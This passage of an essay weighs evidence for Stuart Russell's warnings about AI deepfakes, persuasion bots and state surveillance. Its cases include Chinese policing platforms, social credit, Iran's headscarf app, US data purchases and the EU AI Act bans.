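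### Deepfakes in experiments and elections

A written description is now enough to make a convincing fake, as Russell expected. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025, turn a text prompt into a short, realistic video with matching speech. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants in total and found that people distinguished real from fake correctly about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Those studies mostly used fakes made with older tools.

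Fooling someone is far from giving them what Russell calls "unshakeable beliefs". Barari, Lucas and Munger ran the experiment closest to his example of the bribed senator, reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. They showed Americans an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. More than 40% of those who saw the deepfake believed it, but an audio recording or a written headline about the same scandal was about as convincing.

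That fits what happened in the elections of 2024. In January, robocalls using a fake of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, but such cases were rarer than many people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of the cases were not meant to deceive anyone, and that content similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Both counts cover only fakes that somebody noticed, and both predate Veo 3 and Sora 2.

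A fake can also do harm by making real recordings easier to deny. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians gained support by calling a true scandal fake when it was reported in writing, but not when it was shown on video. The experiments took place before realistic video was easy to generate, so such denials may now work better against video. Politicians have tried this excuse. In September 2025, Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI, although a White House official had already explained it as maintenance work.

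### False accounts and trust in news

Russell's other route to information collapse is the volume of false accounts. The Russian campaign of 2016 offers a test of this, and he told the Senate that such campaigns were getting cheaper. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to what had appeared in their Twitter feeds. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of those users were already strong Republicans. Exposure had no detectable relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. If the 2016 campaign achieved so little, the falling cost of running one like it matters less.

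Language models could make false accounts more effective, because an account that used to post slogans can now hold a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already do this. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something similar on Reddit in 2024 and 2025, using AI accounts to argue with users who didn't know they were talking to a machine. They reported in a draft that the accounts changed minds several times as often as human commenters did, and that tailoring replies to a user's posting history added almost nothing. After an outcry over the lack of consent, they decided not to publish. Nobody has properly reviewed the result, but the experiment does suggest that some people will argue with a chatbot without being paid.

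Surveys show distrust but no general collapse. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covers 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years and four points below the pandemic peak. Trust ranged from 67% in Finland to 22% in Greece and Hungary. These countries have access to much the same AI tools, so the tools can't explain most of the difference. More than half of respondents worried about telling true from false online. When asked where they would check a doubtful claim, the largest group, 38%, named a news source they trust. In a full information collapse, people would have no such source to name.

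But a trust survey can't show whether people trust the right things. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied. False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones, and left them feeling just as well informed.

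## Government surveillance and behavior scoring in documents and field studies

Russell begins his argument about an automated Stasi with how many people the real one needed, but the estimate he repeats, more than 25% of the working-age population, is far too high. Bundesarchiv's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*, a page from the German archive that keeps the Stasi's files, gives about 189,000 informants in 1989, or one for about every 90 East Germans. If about 10 million of the country's 16 million people were of working age, informants made up roughly 2% of that group.

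Historians dispute the figure of 189,000, but their dispute doesn't support Russell's estimate. The figure comes from Helmut Müller-Enbergs. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, another historian, put the number at about half that, though the records agency he worked for kept to the higher figure, according to the encyclopedia article *Unofficial collaborator*. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports Müller-Enbergs's total for the Stasi's entire existence as 620,000, which is still far below a quarter of working-age adults. Russell's estimate may go back to John Koehler's 1999 history of the Stasi, which adds a guess at the number of occasional informers and arrives at one informer for every 6.5 citizens, or about 2.5 million people.

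The argument about labor still holds after the correction. Watching one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time workers. The Stasi had about 280,000 employees and informants, of whom about 91,000 were employees. If all 280,000 had done nothing but watch people for 40 hours a week, they could have covered about 67,000 people, or 0.4% of the population. Even with Koehler's figure of 2.5 million informers, they could have covered only about 4%.

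But the smaller number also suggests that the Stasi intimidated a whole country while closely watching few of its people. If much of a state's control comes from fear, suddenly being able to watch everyone may add less control than Russell's comparison implies.

### Cameras and operators in China

Chinese police have automated much of their video monitoring. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe the "City Brain" of Shanghai's Pudong district, which was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, according to news reports in 2021. In 2023 a town in the district ordered a platform to analyze 2,300 video sources, which the technology company Baidu built. The specification required software that spots illegal parking and street vendors and raises an alarm when a crowd gathers. According to the specification,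 the platform would "completely overturn the previous model of manual monitoring".

Procurement documents like this one are good evidence of what officials wanted and whom they hired. They don't show whether the crowd alarm works, how often it goes off, or what the police do when it does. Ryan and colleagues did not check the claims in detail, and they warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate. Police success stories need the same caution. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that the City Brain in Hangzhou recognized a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes, but such newspapers don't report the fugitives the system missed.

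Leaked documents can reveal consequences that tenders would not mention. Documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 describe a police platform in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Early versions misidentified some people and wrongly rated others as high risk, yet according to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow the platform unquestioningly. This is the clearest case of a government acting on automated flags at scale, but the figures cover only one week in one region. The platform also depended on a great deal of human work, since police gathered much of the data at checkpoints and on home visits.

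Machines have had more trouble understanding what people say, the ability Russell considered new. AI systems now do much of China's online censorship and can delete banned posts within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded language and shifts in what is politically sensitive. They also need people to read posts in Uyghur and Tibetan, the languages of some of the people the government most wants to watch. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly to monitor them, so the state is paying for models that can.

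Requests to ChatGPT give another partial view. The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned users who were debugging code and writing sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool that probably came from China. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), a later user wanted plans for a "probe" that would scan six foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body used either tool. These cases show that people wanted to build such tools, perhaps only to sell them.

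OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. One of these reports claimed that 300 operators in a single province were working on covert campaigns against critics, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI to monitor and profile people and to translate and write posts, but they also did a lot of manual work. Officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord, and in one case they put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. These methods resemble what the Bundesarchiv calls the Stasi's "psychic demolition", in which informants took an active part.

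OpenAI matched some of the online operations to real posts but could not check the offline ones, and people who write status reports often exaggerate their own department's success. If the staffing figure is even roughly right, though, AI has made Chinese operatives more productive without making them unnecessary.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined purchases and tested whether they affected behavior. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government contracts, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software.

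Unusually high unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) led its police to buy more facial recognition technology the next quarter. About 18 additional events of unrest went with about 0.7 additional contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter.

This makes the reverse question hard to answer. Since the police buy more AI in restless places, a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes unrest. The researchers got around this with the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They used 18 weather measurements, together with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest a place would have. Then they asked whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest where the police already owned more AI. Leaving out the controls, the model is:

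unrest = a × weather + b × AI owned + c × (weather × AI owned)

All quantities are in standard deviations, a measure of how much something typically varies. The estimates are 0.92 for a, almost zero for b, and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favorable to protest raises unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI than average, it raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less.

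Two further results fit Russell's account well. Cameras without recognition software had no detectable effect, but cameras and software together cut the effect of the weather by more than half. The reduction therefore depended on being able to process the footage, as he would expect. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the most direct evidence that AI saves a government labor on surveillance, although the departments were still hiring.

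The result is suggestive but far from conclusive. The estimate of c is imprecise, and it is statistically significant at the usual level only with some sets of controls. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so places that bought a lot of police AI may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked the most obvious alternative explanation, that these places had more modern governments, and found that AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no detectable difference.

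Censorship is a harder problem because the unrest counts come from news reports. If the police also became better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall when it hadn't. The researchers found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes that explanation less likely. Even if the effect is real, the data can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or were stopped by the police on the way.

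The November 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns are a rough later test. They spread through Beijing and Shanghai, two of the most heavily monitored cities in the world. Ryan and colleagues recount that the police afterwards tracked down and visited even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the protest. Surveillance evidently did not prevent those protests, though it may have discouraged the people it identified from joining another.

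### Dress rules in Iran

Iran's government still uses informers to enforce its headscarf rules, but it has automated the processing of their reports. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public use an app called Nazer to report vehicles in which a woman isn't wearing a headscarf. They enter the license plate, place and time, and the owner then gets a text message warning that the police may impound the vehicle. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to women in taxis, ambulances and public transport. The investigators also described drones used to look for women without headscarves in Tehran and southern Iran, and facial recognition at the entrance to a university in Tehran.

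An informer with this app can do in seconds what used to require a meeting with an officer and a written report, but the app still depends on people willing to inform on strangers. It also had limited success. Many women in Tehran continued to go out with their hair uncovered, and in December 2024 the government suspended a stricter dress law.

### Purchased data and face searches in freer countries

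Russell pointed out that in relatively free countries, companies already hold the data. The US government can buy some of it. The National Security Agency confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, which he released in January 2024, that it buys records of Americans' internet connections without a warrant. A report for the Director of National Intelligence, made public in 2023, had already acknowledged that commercial data can reveal sensitive and intimate details of people's lives. These admissions show that agencies have access to the data, but much less about how many people the agencies look up or what happens to those people.

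Police use of facial recognition is easier to measure where forces publish results. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests, with 10 false alerts. That is about one arrest for every 3,000 faces, so nearly all the people scanned were of no interest to the police. American immigration agents can use an app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph someone on the street and search government databases for the face. The public learned of the app in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails.

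A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about the use of capable AI models on data like this. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond the law. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and of no interest to it, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with nearly the same point Russell had made in 2019, that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

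The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November. The litigation concerns how the government treated a supplier, so it does not settle how far an agency may go in analyzing data it has bought.

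### What social credit does

China's social credit system mainly targets companies, and the country has no single score that rises and falls with each citizen's conduct. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, analyzed official documents in 2021 and found that nearly three quarters dealt with companies and only about a tenth with individuals.

The most important list for individuals is the courts' blacklist of people who fail to obey judgments against them, usually by not paying a debt. People on it can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. By the middle of 2019, the authorities had blocked about 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 6 million to buy train tickets. These figures count refusals, so one person could be counted many times, and they are weak evidence of how many debtors paid. The punishment is harsh and can affect parts of life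 far removed from the debt, but it follows a fixed rule, and a debtor can normally get off the list by paying. Russell's scenario of training a whole population is much more ambitious.

Some local pilots came closer to it. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, gave each resident 1,000 points, deducted points for offenses such as traffic violations, and added them for volunteering and donations. In 2018 a resident told *Foreign Policy* that drivers started stopping at crosswalks because they feared losing points, and then got used to it. One remark in a magazine is thin evidence, but it bears on Russell's complaint that scoring reduces kindness to something like stopping at a red light. The complaint has more force against points for volunteering than against much of Rongcheng's scheme, which covered traffic and litter, where a habit formed for the wrong reason is still useful.

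People can also game those points, as Goodhart's law predicts, because someone who has lost points can earn them back with a donation. There seems to be no good measurement of how often people did this. The pilots also have not tested the objection that a single standard of virtue suits nobody, because each city wrote its own rules. In 2010, Chinese newspapers criticized an earlier scheme in Suining county, comparing it to the "good citizen" certificates of the Japanese occupation.

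The central government has since tried to limit how much local governments improvise. Guidance in March 2025 set out 23 measures for a more uniform system with a firmer legal basis, and rules in force since April 2026 make it easier for people and companies to clear their records. Rongcheng had already made its personal scoring voluntary. These changes suggest that China is not moving toward a universal score, though they don't guarantee that local officials will show restraint.

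The closest match to Russell's scenario may be in China's prisons. Ryan and colleagues describe a company that offers prisons software for scoring each inmate's dangerousness, "viciousness" and difficulty of reform. A prison in Guangzhou used facial recognition at roll call to flag inmates who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened. Such a system gives inmates a strong reason to look calm, which is the "outward harmony masking inner misery" that Russell feared. However, the evidence comes from advertisements and state media, and neither includes inmates' own accounts.

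Scores are also used in criminal cases. Two academics with inside access to a Shanghai system found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, to help decide matters such as arrest and bail. Defendants learned the recommendation but not how the system had reached it. In a related system, prosecutors who want to be more lenient than the model recommends have to explain why and fill in an approval form, which may influence their behavior more reliably than any score influences that of suspects.

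In a 2018 survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Many respondents were probably thinking of commercial schemes that offer perks. In a later experiment by Kostka, Xu Xu and Xun Cao, Chinese students became less supportive when they learned that the government could use the system for repression, so part of the approval depends on what people have been allowed to know.

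Fear may account for another part. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues asked Chinese citizens about the Communist Party, some directly and others through a method that hides each individual's answer. Support was above 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with the indirect method. That study wasn't about social credit, so the gap can't be applied directly to Kostka's result. Still, only 1% of Kostka's respondents disapproved, which is reason for some suspicion, and 19% neither approved nor disapproved, a safe answer for someone who would rather not say.

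### The European bans

The European Union has banned some of what Russell described. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that score people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. It would probably apply to an AI system that denied someone a train ticket for criticizing officials online. Ordinary credit scoring for loans remains legal if it follows the relevant law. The ban covers only AI systems that score people, so it would not apply to most of China's social credit system, which keeps records on companies and uses conventional databases.

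A separate ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. It applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Automated blackmail would easily meet that test, though it was already a crime. A social media feed that makes its users slightly more hostile to the opposing political party probably would not, because the harm to each user is small and hard to prove.

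The act's largest gap is its exemption for systems used exclusively for national security. An intelligence agency like the Stasi that built such a system would be subject to human rights law and its own country's courts, but not to these bans. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes.

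Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but many countries missed that month's deadline for naming who would be responsible. There seems to be no public record of a fine under either the scoring ban or the manipulation ban. This may be because few companies were doing these things in Europe, or because few regulators have started looking for violations.
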